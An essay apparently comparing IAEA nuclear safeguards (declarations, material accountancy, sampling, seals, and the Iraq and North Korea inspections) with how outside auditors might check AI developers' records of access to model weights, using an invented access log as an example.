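# Nuclear safeguards as a model for AI security audits: declared records and inspector access

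## Declarations, inspections and the security of model weights

Whoever holds something dangerous usually knows the most about it. Outsiders depend on the holder's reports, and have to decide how far to believe them and what to check for themselves. Governments have worked on this problem with nuclear material for more than half a century. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what uranium, plutonium and thorium they have, and the agency sends inspectors to check. These checks are called "safeguards".

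Companies that build advanced AI models hold their most sensitive asset, the model weights, as files that anyone who copies them can run. The company itself keeps the records of who opened these files, so an auditor or official checking whether the weights are secure starts from the company's own account, much as a nuclear inspector starts from a state's declaration. The nuclear cases are useful because some states' declarations turned out to be false or badly incomplete, and the history of how inspectors found this out, or failed to, is well documented.

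### The agency and the treaty

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace it to President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. It opened in 1957 to both promote and control civilian nuclear technology. A Board of Governors of 35 member states oversees its work and decides what to do when a state appears to have broken its obligations.

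The IAEA's inspectorate is small for its job. The agency puts its core inspectorate at a little over 275 people, who cover more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked. Even with the cameras, an inspectorate of that size can't watch everything and doesn't try to. It gets most of the information it uses from the states.

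The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives and agrees to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, anywhere under its control.

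The "all" was new. Before the treaty, the agency typically safeguarded particular items, such as a reactor or a load of fuel that one country had supplied to another, and a state could quite legitimately keep other material that no inspector ever saw. An NPT state has no such freedom. (There is an exception for military uses that are not explosive, such as submarine propulsion, but the state has to make an arrangement with the agency first.)

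The treaty did not specify the procedures. A committee of nearly 50 states worked on them in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971, and its work became the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known in the field by its number, INFCIRC/153. The document is not binding by itself, but each state uses it as the basis for negotiating its own comprehensive safeguards agreement.

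### From the initial report to the yearly conclusion

Under such an agreement, the operators of each facility measure their material and keep records, which the state compiles into reports for the IAEA. The IAEA text requires the agency to verify the findings of the state's accounting system, including through "independent measurements and observations". The agency must also make full use of that system and avoid duplicating it unnecessarily.

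The state first submits an initial report, which lists all the nuclear material that will come under safeguards. It must send this report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It also provides design information for each facility, describing what the plant does, how material flows through it, and where the operators take measurements.

Inspectors then check the initial report through ad hoc inspections. At this stage, they may go to any location where the report, or any inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material. They normally give at least a week's notice.

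Meanwhile the agency and the state settle the details for each facility, including a list of "strategic points" where inspectors can make the measurements and observations they need. Routine inspections begin once that list exists. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the facility's records, measure material, take samples, check seals and cameras, and look into the causes of any material unaccounted for, which is the difference between the recorded stock and the measured stock. The agency gives only 24 hours' notice at the plants that handle the most sensitive material, and it may carry out some routine inspections with no notice. But access also narrows, because on a routine inspection the inspectors may visit only the agreed strategic points and consult only the records that the agreement requires.

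If the agency considers the information it has obtained inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover additional places or documents. It must consult the state first, and the additional access requires the state's agreement. If the matter is essential and urgent, however, the Board can call on the state to act without delay.

INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state only how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. The agency now also draws a conclusion about each state every year and reports it to the Board. It weighs the state's reports against its own inspection results and outside material such as satellite images, scientific publications and a small amount of information from third parties. According to the IAEA safeguards glossary, absolute assurance is not possible, and the agency aims for "credible"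 assurance.

The IAEA likens nuclear accounting to a bank audit. The analogy is a good one because it shows that an inspector has three things to compare: the state's report in Vienna, the books at the facility, and the material itself. If the report doesn't match the books, someone has reported inaccurately. If the books don't match the material, material may be missing or the measurements may be poor. An auditor who received only the report couldn't make either check.

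States set limits on this access. Under the IAEA text, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state regards design information as particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine the documents on the state's premises but have no right to keep a copy or send one to Vienna, provided that the documents stay available for further examination.

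### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it states is true. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that should be in it.

Suppose a state declares 40 drums of uranium oxide in one warehouse. Inspectors count and weigh the drums, send samples to a laboratory, and find that everything matches the books. If the state also has six drums in a shed in another province that it has never reported, its declaration is correct but incomplete, and checking the drums in the warehouse will not reveal the other six.

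According to IAEA training slides, verifying correctness supports the claim that the state has not diverted the material it declared, and verifying completeness supports the claim that it has no undeclared material. An inspector checking correctness can use the declaration to decide where to go, but one checking completeness has to look for things the state left out, which could be anywhere in the country.

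The people who designed the system knew this. According to Carlson and colleagues, they assumed in the 1970s that a state that wanted a bomb would have secret plants, but that material would probably pass between those plants and the declared ones, where inspectors could hope to notice an anomaly. The agency thought that inspectors could not detect a wholly separate secret programme with the methods of the time, and that states would never let them roam the country in search of hidden sites. It expected governments with intelligence services to look for such programmes and pass on what they found. The agency was therefore relying heavily on other people's information, and events in Iraq later tested that reliance.

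The agency was still responsible for checking that declarations were complete. INFCIRC/153 gives it the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and during the negotiations the drafters rejected a proposal to confine inspections to the material that a state had reported. The IAEA glossary likewise states that the scope of a comprehensive agreement is not limited to what the state has declared. Much of the later history of safeguards comes from the mismatch between this responsibility, which covers the whole country, and routine access, which is limited to a list of strategic points.

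The IAEA's yearly conclusions also reflect this distinction. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 182 of them had comprehensive agreements. Of those, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, which gives inspectors wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137, but for 61 it could conclude this only about declared material. According to an EU statement to the Board in June 2026, 75 states again had the wider conclusion, and the agency was still working towards it for 63. The narrower conclusion is not an accusation, since the agency may not have finished its evaluation, but it does not rule out undeclared nuclear material.

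### Model weights and the record of access

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them, often for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the model is useful. The weights are then stored in files. A model with 900 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of the training without paying for it and needs only suitable hardware to run the model. The developer's loss is commercial, but the loss of control probably matters more to everyone else. While a model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can watch for people who use it to plan cyberattacks and can cut them off, but it can't do this with a stolen copy. The thief can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. There is no practical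 way to get the copy back or to learn how many more copies the thief has made.

A developer relies largely on its weight-access log to know whether something like this has happened. The log records which person, program or machine read, copied or moved the weights, and when. Software writes an entry each time, and a useful entry also includes the amount of data, its destination and the approval for the action. Here are four invented entries for a model of the size just described.

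| Time | Who or what | Action | Data | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March, 02:10 | Deployment service | Read the full model onto the machines that serve customers | 1.8 TB | Standing rule |
| 14 March, 09:40 | Engineer K | Read three of the 96 weight files on a research machine | 56 GB | Ticket 4410, "debug three files" |
| 14 March, 23:55 | Engineer K | Copied the full model to a temporary storage area | 1.8 TB | Ticket 4410 |
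| 15 March, 00:20 | Administrator account | Switched off access logging for 40 minutes | None | "Maintenance" |

An outside reviewer might never see this table. The developer might instead send its own summary, stating that one automated service and one employee accessed the weights on 14 and 15 March, each with an approval on file, and that the logs show no access by unauthorised accounts.

The summary is accurate, but it omits that the engineer had permission to debug three files and, about fourteen hours later, copied all 96 under the same ticket. It also omits where the copy went and that somebody switched off the logging 25 minutes after the copy. These events may have an innocent explanation, since engineers do need full copies for tests and servers do need maintenance. But a reviewer with the log entries would have reason to ask who could read the temporary storage area and whether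 any other system was recording during the 40 minutes without logging, while a reviewer with only the summary would not.

Whoever wrote the summary also made an easily overlooked judgement that ticket 4410 covered the midnight copy. With the raw log, the reviewer could have decided this independently and might have disagreed.

The raw log is still the developer's own record, though, and the nuclear terms apply to it too. The log is incorrect if someone has altered an entry, and incomplete if someone copied the weights while logging was off or if an old backup sits on a server that was never connected to the logging system. Every entry in the table could be accurate and the weights could still have left the building by a route the log does not cover, just as the 40 drums could all be in order while six others stood in a shed.

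The history of nuclear safeguards may help answer two questions. The first is when an outsider can trust the records that an inspected party keeps about itself, and in particular when a developer's log is good evidence of what happened to the model weights. The second is whether a reviewer needs only a summary of the log or must see selected entries, the whole log, or the machines that write it.

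## Iraq before 1991: accurate accounts and an undeclared programme

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969. IAEA inspectors came twice a year to check the nuclear material it had declared, and they found no sign of a weapons programme. In 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors went back with far greater powers. Iraq could still account for the declared material, but it had never reported several uranium enrichment projects, a bomb design programme and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium.

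The way routine inspections work explains both why the accounts looked sound and why the rest escaped notice.

### Keeping and checking the books

Nuclear accountancy starts by dividing a plant into material balance areas, such as a reactor, a storeroom or one stage of a fuel factory. The operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that crosses an area's boundary and, when necessary, all the material inside it.

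The operator records each receipt and shipment in a ledger and keeps the supporting papers, such as weighing records and laboratory results. Adding the receipts to the last measured stock and subtracting the shipments gives the "book inventory", the amount that should be there. Usually once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory, listing and measuring what is actually there. IAEA inspectors come during this stocktaking or soon after it. They calculate the book inventory themselves from the ledger and supporting papers, and then test the operator's list.

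The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Receipts" here means every increase, including plutonium that forms in a reactor, and "shipments" means every decrease, including waste that the operator has measured and thrown away.

Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. Its books should then show 140 kg. If the operator measures 137 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

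Whether 3 kg matters depends on the plant. In a store of sealed items the operator can count them, so the MUF should be zero and any other figure needs an explanation. A factory that handles powders or liquids can't expect zero, because every measurement has some error and some powder sticks to the equipment. The IAEA glossary gives 0.5% as the expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) of a material balance at a plutonium fuel factory. On 500 kg that is 2.5 kg, so a MUF of 3 kg is unremarkable. Measuring more often helps only with random errors, not with a scale that always reads slightly high.

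A state that wants plutonium can remove 3 kg, write nothing false in the ledger, and let the loss pass as measurement error, which the glossary calls "diversion into MUF". Alternatively, it can remove the plutonium and list the emptied cans as full. The balance then shows no loss, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring one of those cans.

### Significant quantities and deadlines

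The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for material lost in processing, so it differs from a critical mass.

The agency also needs to know how soon it must notice a loss. It starts from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. This depends heavily on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7% found in nature. The significant quantities and conversion times below are from the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary. The timeliness goals, which set how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion, are those listed by Carlson and colleagues.

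| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Separated highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
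| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs, including secret ones, and has finished all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

### Choosing which cans to measure

A store may hold hundreds of cans, more than inspectors have time to measure, so they pick some at random. The glossary gives a formula for how many:

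n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of cans to measure and N is the number in the store. β is the agency's accepted chance of missing a diversion, and d is the number of cans the state would have to falsify to hide the loss of a significant quantity.

If inspectors measure n cans out of N, they miss any given falsified can with probability 1 − n/N. The probability that they miss all d falsified cans is therefore roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

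If there are 200 cans, each supposed to hold 1 kg of plutonium, a state that wants 8 kg has to empty at least eight of them, so d = 8. If the agency accepts a 10% chance of missing the diversion, β = 0.1. The eighth root of 0.1 is about 0.75, so the sample size is 200 × (1 − 0.75), or about 50. The exact result is slightly above 50, and the agency rounds up, so inspectors would measure 51 cans. Measuring about a quarter of the cans gives them a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one. A 50% chance would require 17 cans, and a 20% chance would require six.

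This works only if the operator can't predict which cans the inspectors will choose. It also assumes that their instruments can detect a falsified can. Instead of emptying eight cans, the state could take 40 g from each of the 200. Any can the inspectors picked would then be short, but they would notice only if they could measure a 4% shortage. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods. A quick radiation reading is enough to reveal an empty can or a dummy, but a small shortage may require laboratory analysis, which inspectors reserve for a few cans.

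An auditor could use the formula on invoices or weight-access log entries as well as plutonium, but would need a value for N. At a nuclear stocktaking, the inspectors start from a list of items prepared by the operator.

### Seals and cameras

After measuring a can, inspectors may seal it to avoid measuring it again at every visit. If the seal is intact when they return, the earlier measurement still stands. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

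A simple seal is a loop of wire through the container's lid, closed by a small body with a number and unique markings that let inspectors detect a swapped copy. Inspectors check some types on the spot and take others back to Vienna. More elaborate seals have a battery and a circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre and records each time someone opens the loop. Inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could get into the container without breaking the seal.

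Cameras cover movements that seals can't prevent, such as lifting fuel out of a reactor. Both devices also help during stocktaking. Inspectors can seal a batch they have not yet reached, so that the operator can't move cans from a room they have finished counting into one they are about to count. A state might also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, so the agency sometimes sends teams to two plants at once.

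Seals break by accident, and operators may have to cut one in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove that anyone has taken any material. The inspectors have to measure the material again whenever a seal is broken.

### Plants too large for the arithmetic

All this works well in a storeroom, but in a large plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, ordinary measurement error can exceed a significant quantity.

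The IAEA used to estimate the smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect as 3.29 × δ × A, where δ is the relative uncertainty of the measurements and A is the amount of material that passes through the plant between stocktakings. The 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard deviations. The agency must set the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above zero to keep false alarms to 5%, and a real loss must be another 1.645 above that to set off the alarm 95% of the time. For the fuel factory described earlier, the smallest detectable loss is 3.29 × 2.5 kg, or 8.2 kg. That is almost exactly one significant quantity of plutonium, so a factory of that size is about the largest that accountancy can safeguard on its own.

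Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium, can be far larger. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller assumed a measurement uncertainty of 1% at a Japanese plant at Rokkasho with a capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He found that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it had happened.

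The figure of about 246 kg implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium pass through the plant each year, because 3.29 times a 1% measurement error on 7.5 tonnes is about 246 kg. That flow is a little under 1% of the spent fuel. A significant quantity is only about 0.1% of the flow, a tenth of the measurement error.

The 1% figure dates from operating experience in the 1970s, but the IAEA still listed it in its 2022 glossary as the expected value for plutonium reprocessing. More frequent stocktaking would help, because less material passes through between balances. By the same arithmetic, a monthly balance would lower the threshold to about 20 kg, still more than two significant quantities. Carlson and colleagues confirm that accountancy alone can't detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year at the largest plants, and that the agency and a group of states drew up special guidelines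 for those plants.

For a time the IAEA accepted a weaker target at such plants, based on what instruments could then detect, but it later dropped that target. Some saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman, a critic of commercial plutonium use at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggests it could equally be a way of hiding how poor the method was.

At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator thought the plutonium was stuck inside the sealed cabinets where staff handled it, and had built an instrument to measure it there. But the instrument had an uncertainty of about 15%, or more than 10 kg, so the reading could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was gone. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public, then spent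 $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the equipment, and by November 1996 had brought the MUF below 10 kg.

At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium for some eight months before the accounting staff noticed a discrepancy. The accounts revealed the problem before the plant's safety instruments did, and several of those instruments were not working. The plutonium was still inside the building. Lyman did not report evidence of theft in either case, but for a long time the accounts could not have ruled it out.

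Iraq had no plant on this scale. It had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. The stock there was small and mostly fuel that inspectors could count, so measurement error was not the problem.

### Four locations at Tuwaitha

The declared facilities were all at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, south of Baghdad. Thorne, who had been a senior member of the IAEA's safeguards staff, led one of the 1991 inspections. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), he estimates that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site and says they clearly represented only part of the activity there. The press had speculated for years about secret work, he writes, but the agency had no hard information.

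In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American national laboratory, a safeguards veteran remembers Tuwaitha as a huge complex with hundreds of buildings. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq surrounded the site with an earth bank more than 30 metres high and put anti-aircraft guns on top. Inspectors had access to four specific locations inside the bank. According to the veteran, every part of the Iraqi weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors were visiting twice a year.

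The ordinary rules confined routine inspections to agreed strategic points. Inspectors could see other buildings on the site, but they had little basis for asking to enter one without a specific reason to think it held undeclared nuclear material.

### The first inspection after the war

The UN Security Council changed the rules for Iraq in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and any related equipment and plants. The IAEA was to inspect them at once, together with any further site that a new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), chose to name. (UNSCOM later faced accusations of spying.)

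In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq said it had nothing to declare. The chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that the head of the agency's new Iraq team, Maurizio Zifferero, wrote the next day to ask for clarification. On 27 April Iraq sent a second declaration, which listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium production plant at Al Qaim, near the Syrian border.

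*IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the sites Iraq had not declared. They included the factories that prepared uranium for enrichment, the enrichment plants and the places where Iraq was working on the bomb.

The first team, which had 35 members, reached Iraq in mid-May. Precise bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha and struck the centre of every important building. Half the team looked for the declared nuclear fuel and, Thorne reports, quickly found most of it. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated, highly enriched fuel to farmland at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits. They showed the inspectors the pits and helped them measure the contents. If the agency had checked only whether Iraq still had the material it had declared, the result would have been reassuring.

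The rest of the team had a harder time examining the site itself. Someone had stripped the equipment out of the ruined buildings. In one area, some buildings seemed to have been damaged further after the air raids, and somebody had spread rubble from elsewhere over the ground. The inspectors also saw traces of burned records. This suggested that Iraq was hiding something but gave little idea of what it was.

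The best clue came from Tarmiya, a site that UNSCOM had named. Iraq had declared that it made electrical transformers there, but the inspectors noticed that the site had many identical distribution cabinets and had needed far more electricity than making transformers takes. They did not yet know what the power had been for, but they could see that the declared use was wrong, and they took photographs.

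### Discs in the ground

Foreign governments had also been collecting information, and before the first inspection they gave the IAEA some of it in edited form. It pointed to a secret programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Iraq did have one, but had put much more work into another enrichment method.

Immediately after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs from a spot outside Tuwaitha and taking them away. Information also emerged about a programme to enrich uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a machine called a calutron fires electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply than uranium-238, so the two land in different places and can be collected separately. The process needs very large magnets and a lot of electricity. The United States had used it in the Manhattan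 Project, its wartime bomb programme, and then abandoned it for a cheaper method.

Veterans of the American calutrons studied the photographs from Tarmiya and could explain both the electrical load and the discs, which were magnets. Thorne disagrees with commentators who called the process obsolete, because computers and magnet technology had improved a great deal since the 1940s. A country willing to spend the money could do much better with it than the Americans had.

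Identifying the programme took both photographs and inspections. The satellite and aerial photographs could not have shown what was inside the buildings at Tarmiya, and without the photographs the inspectors would not have known about the discs. In the 1970s, the designers of safeguards had hoped for roughly this division of labour, but it had failed in Iraq for years before the war. When governments did supply a lead in the spring of 1991, it concerned the lesser of the two enrichment efforts.

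### The convoy at Falluja

The second team arrived on 22 June and set out to find the magnets. It went first to the military camp at Abu Ghraib, where the equipment had reportedly been moved, but the Iraqis refused to let the inspectors in. They allowed access three days later, after protests at the highest level, but by then the equipment was gone.

Intelligence soon located it again, at a camp near Falluja. This time the inspectors arrived at the gate without warning, on 28 June, and the guards refused them entry. Two inspectors climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it, through village markets and onto a motorway, and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy lorries carrying calutron parts. The drivers had left in such a hurry that much of the load was uncovered and several lorries had stalled. The inspectors photographed the load in detail,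 although Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

The visits to these two camps show how much the notice period mattered. At Abu Ghraib, three days gave Iraq enough time to remove about a hundred lorry-loads of equipment. At Falluja, the inspectors never got through the gate, but they still obtained the evidence because they had come unannounced.

### Admissions after exposure

Iraq made a third declaration on 7 July, when inspectors had the photographs and the Security Council was considering further pressure. It admitted to an extensive electromagnetic enrichment programme and to smaller efforts with centrifuges and chemical methods. It also reported laboratory work on extracting plutonium. According to Thorne, Iraq still maintained that it had complied with the NPT and its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board formally found Iraq in breach on 18 July.

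The new declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. Some of it came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's own phosphate fertiliser industry. Iraq had already turned part of it into uranium tetrachloride, which calutrons use. At 10 tonnes per significant quantity, the undeclared total was about 40 significant quantities, although Iraq would have had to enrich the uranium before using it in a bomb.

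According to the IAEA chronology, Iraq provided another list at the end of July, confirming a plan to make uranium fuel in secret, irradiate it in the IRT-5000 research reactor and extract plutonium from it. The reactor was one of the four locations that inspectors had been visiting. In this case, Iraq had been hiding something inside a declared facility, and routine inspections had not revealed it.

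This was partly because Iraq had separated only about 6 g of plutonium, less than a thousandth of the 8 kg that inspections aimed to detect. The undeclared fuel had also never been recorded in the accounts, so Iraq could put it into the reactor after one inspection and remove it before the next without creating a discrepancy. Iraqi scientists had still learned how to make plutonium, and a threshold based only on quantity doesn't measure that knowledge.

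Iraq still denied working on a weapon. In September a sixth team, acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in the centre of Baghdad and found many documents, apparently through a lapse in Iraqi security. According to FAS, Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force and kept them for about six hours, and Iraq later said they had used the time to remove all the papers that came from the group working on the bomb itself. The next day the inspectors tried to leave with more documents, and the authorities held them in a car park for several days while television crews broadcast the scene. The inspectors left with a progress report on the weapon's design, and with payrolls and organisation charts that showed a large, well-funded project.

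On 14 October, Iraq acknowledged weapons research. A week later, it admitted that its Al Atheer complex, which it had described as a centre for producing materials, had also been built for the bomb programme. After Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995, Iraq released much more information about its centrifuges and the explosive parts of the weapon.

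Each time, Iraq admitted about as much as the inspectors already had evidence of, and sometimes a little more. A revised declaration therefore gave the IAEA useful information to check, but little reason to believe that the list was now complete. In July 1991, for example, Iraq declared hundreds of tonnes of uranium and three enrichment methods while still concealing its work on a bomb.

### What routine accountancy had missed

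Taking more samples would not have revealed the 400 tonnes of uranium, because none of it was among the N items on the list. Even if the inspectors had measured every item at the four locations before the war, instead of choosing some at random, they would only have confirmed that the declared material was there. Sampling can show that entries on a list are false, but it cannot find anything the list leaves out. Seals and cameras have the same limitation, because inspectors attach them to things they already know about.

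Sources disagree somewhat over how far better access alone would have helped. Carlson and colleagues blame the failure on a lack of procedures for finding a wholly undeclared programme with no obvious links to declared facilities. The IAEA could in principle have asked for a special inspection, but it had no specific location to name. The veteran in the PNNL series concludes from the programme's origins at Tuwaitha that inspectors must be able to look for undeclared work at the places they already visit.

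The veteran is probably right about the early stages. Inspectors free to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha might well have found something, and the plutonium experiments took place partly in a reactor they knew well. But the calutron plant was at Tarmiya, and the uranium was spread over sites from Mosul in the north to the Syrian border. Even with full access to Tuwaitha, inspectors would have needed a reason to go to any of these places.

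The evidence that exposed the programme included a power supply too big for a transformer factory, aerial photographs, documents that Iraq had failed to remove, and a network for buying equipment abroad, which the seventh and eighth teams uncovered. None of this came from Iraq's accounts or reports, but much of it was useful because inspectors could compare it with something Iraq had declared. The cabinets at Tarmiya looked suspicious because Iraq had declared that the site made transformers. A false declaration can therefore still help an inspector who is able to visit the place it describes.

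The inspectors of 1991 also had powers that no ordinary IAEA team has. Under Resolution 687 they could go to military camps without notice, seize documents, and destroy or remove what they found. Iraq had accepted these terms after a military defeat, while under sanctions, but still obstructed the inspectors. Routine inspectors before the war were limited to four locations and two visits a year, so it would be unfair to judge them by what the later teams found. It would also be wrong to assume that ordinary inspections would now find the same things in another country, because even the Additional Protocol, which member states agreed on later, gives inspectors much less access than the 1991 teams had in Iraq.

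Even with these exceptional powers, the IAEA did not claim to have established that Iraq's declarations were complete. By 1998, after seven years of inspections, it had what it called a "technically coherent picture" of the old programme, and Iraq's latest declaration matched it. But according to FAS's summary of its reports, the agency warned that finding "no indication" of banned equipment or activities did not show that there were none. Iraq might have had a duplicate plant, which a coherent picture of everything else would not have revealed.

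## North Korea, 1992–1993: samples that contradicted the declaration

In Iraq, inspectors uncovered the undeclared programme after a war, with powers that ordinary inspectors lack. A year later, inspectors in North Korea, working under a standard safeguards agreement, found that the state's declaration was false, largely by analysing dust and liquid waste. They then needed to know how much plutonium North Korea had left out, but the best evidence was in places it would not let them inspect.

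### A single campaign in 1990

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allowed it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement (Carlson 2020, *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*), but the agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. By then North Korea had been running a reactor it had built itself at Nyongbyon, north of Pyongyang, for about six years. Next to the reactor, North Korea had a large unfinished plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

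North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May 1992. Its officials said the plant had run only once, in the spring of 1990, to process a few fuel rods whose metal casing had failed in the reactor. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared plutonium at about 100 grams, and *North Korea, IAEA Special Inspections, and the Future of the Nonproliferation Regime* (Dembinski, 1995) puts it at 90 grams. Either figure is little more than 1% of a significant quantity.

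Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, toured the site a week later. He later told the UN Security Council that he had asked whether there had been a pilot plant (IAEA, 1993). The North Koreans said they had gone straight from a 1970s experiment that yielded a few grams to building the Radiochemical Laboratory. They also invited IAEA officials to visit any site in the country, whether or not it was in the initial report.

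The inspectors who followed took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled the purified plutonium, although North Korea was not obliged to allow this at the time. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector who later ran the division responsible for North Korea, explains in the PNNL series that the agency's techniques had improved very quickly because of Iraq, and that the North Koreans did not know how much a wipe could reveal. When inspectors asked for some of the most radioactive waste, the North Koreans improvised a way to reach it, and later said that several operators had received excessive doses of radiation doing so.

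### What the samples showed

According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Plutonium-239 forms first, and the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of it turns into plutonium-240 and plutonium-241. The proportions of these isotopes therefore indicate how much the fuel has been irradiated.

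Plutonium isotopes behave almost identically in a chemical process, so a reprocessing plant can't change their proportions. A little plutonium always ends up in the waste, and its isotopic proportions should match those of the plutonium product if both came from the same fuel. Both should also fit the irradiation history the operator declared.

The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and on the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium North Korea had declared, which implied that the plant had also processed other fuel. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, so each rod would have contained more plutonium. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". There should have been other waste somewhere that matched the declared plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the waste.

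The wipes also gave dates. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so each separation resets the clock to zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation, in years, is roughly:

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

One year after separation, there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, rising to about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. The IAEA's results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the 1990 operation.

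Incomplete purification makes plutonium look older than it is, and a wipe that picks up dust from two operations gives a date between the two. But neither error would make plutonium purified in 1990 look as if it was purified in 1991.

North Korea said that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed properly for differences in irradiation between fuel rods. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could account for a few of the discrepancies if North Korea's description of how it had run the reactor was true. It could not account for the glove boxes, because they were in the new plant and the old experiment had taken place in a different laboratory. North Korea also produced few operating records to support its explanations, whereas South Africa, whose initial report the IAEA was checking in the same years,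 opened its records to inspectors.

### Grams or kilograms

All these results are ratios, which do not depend on the amount of plutonium. Dust from a 50-gram batch can have the same isotope ratios and age as dust from a 5-kilogram batch. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

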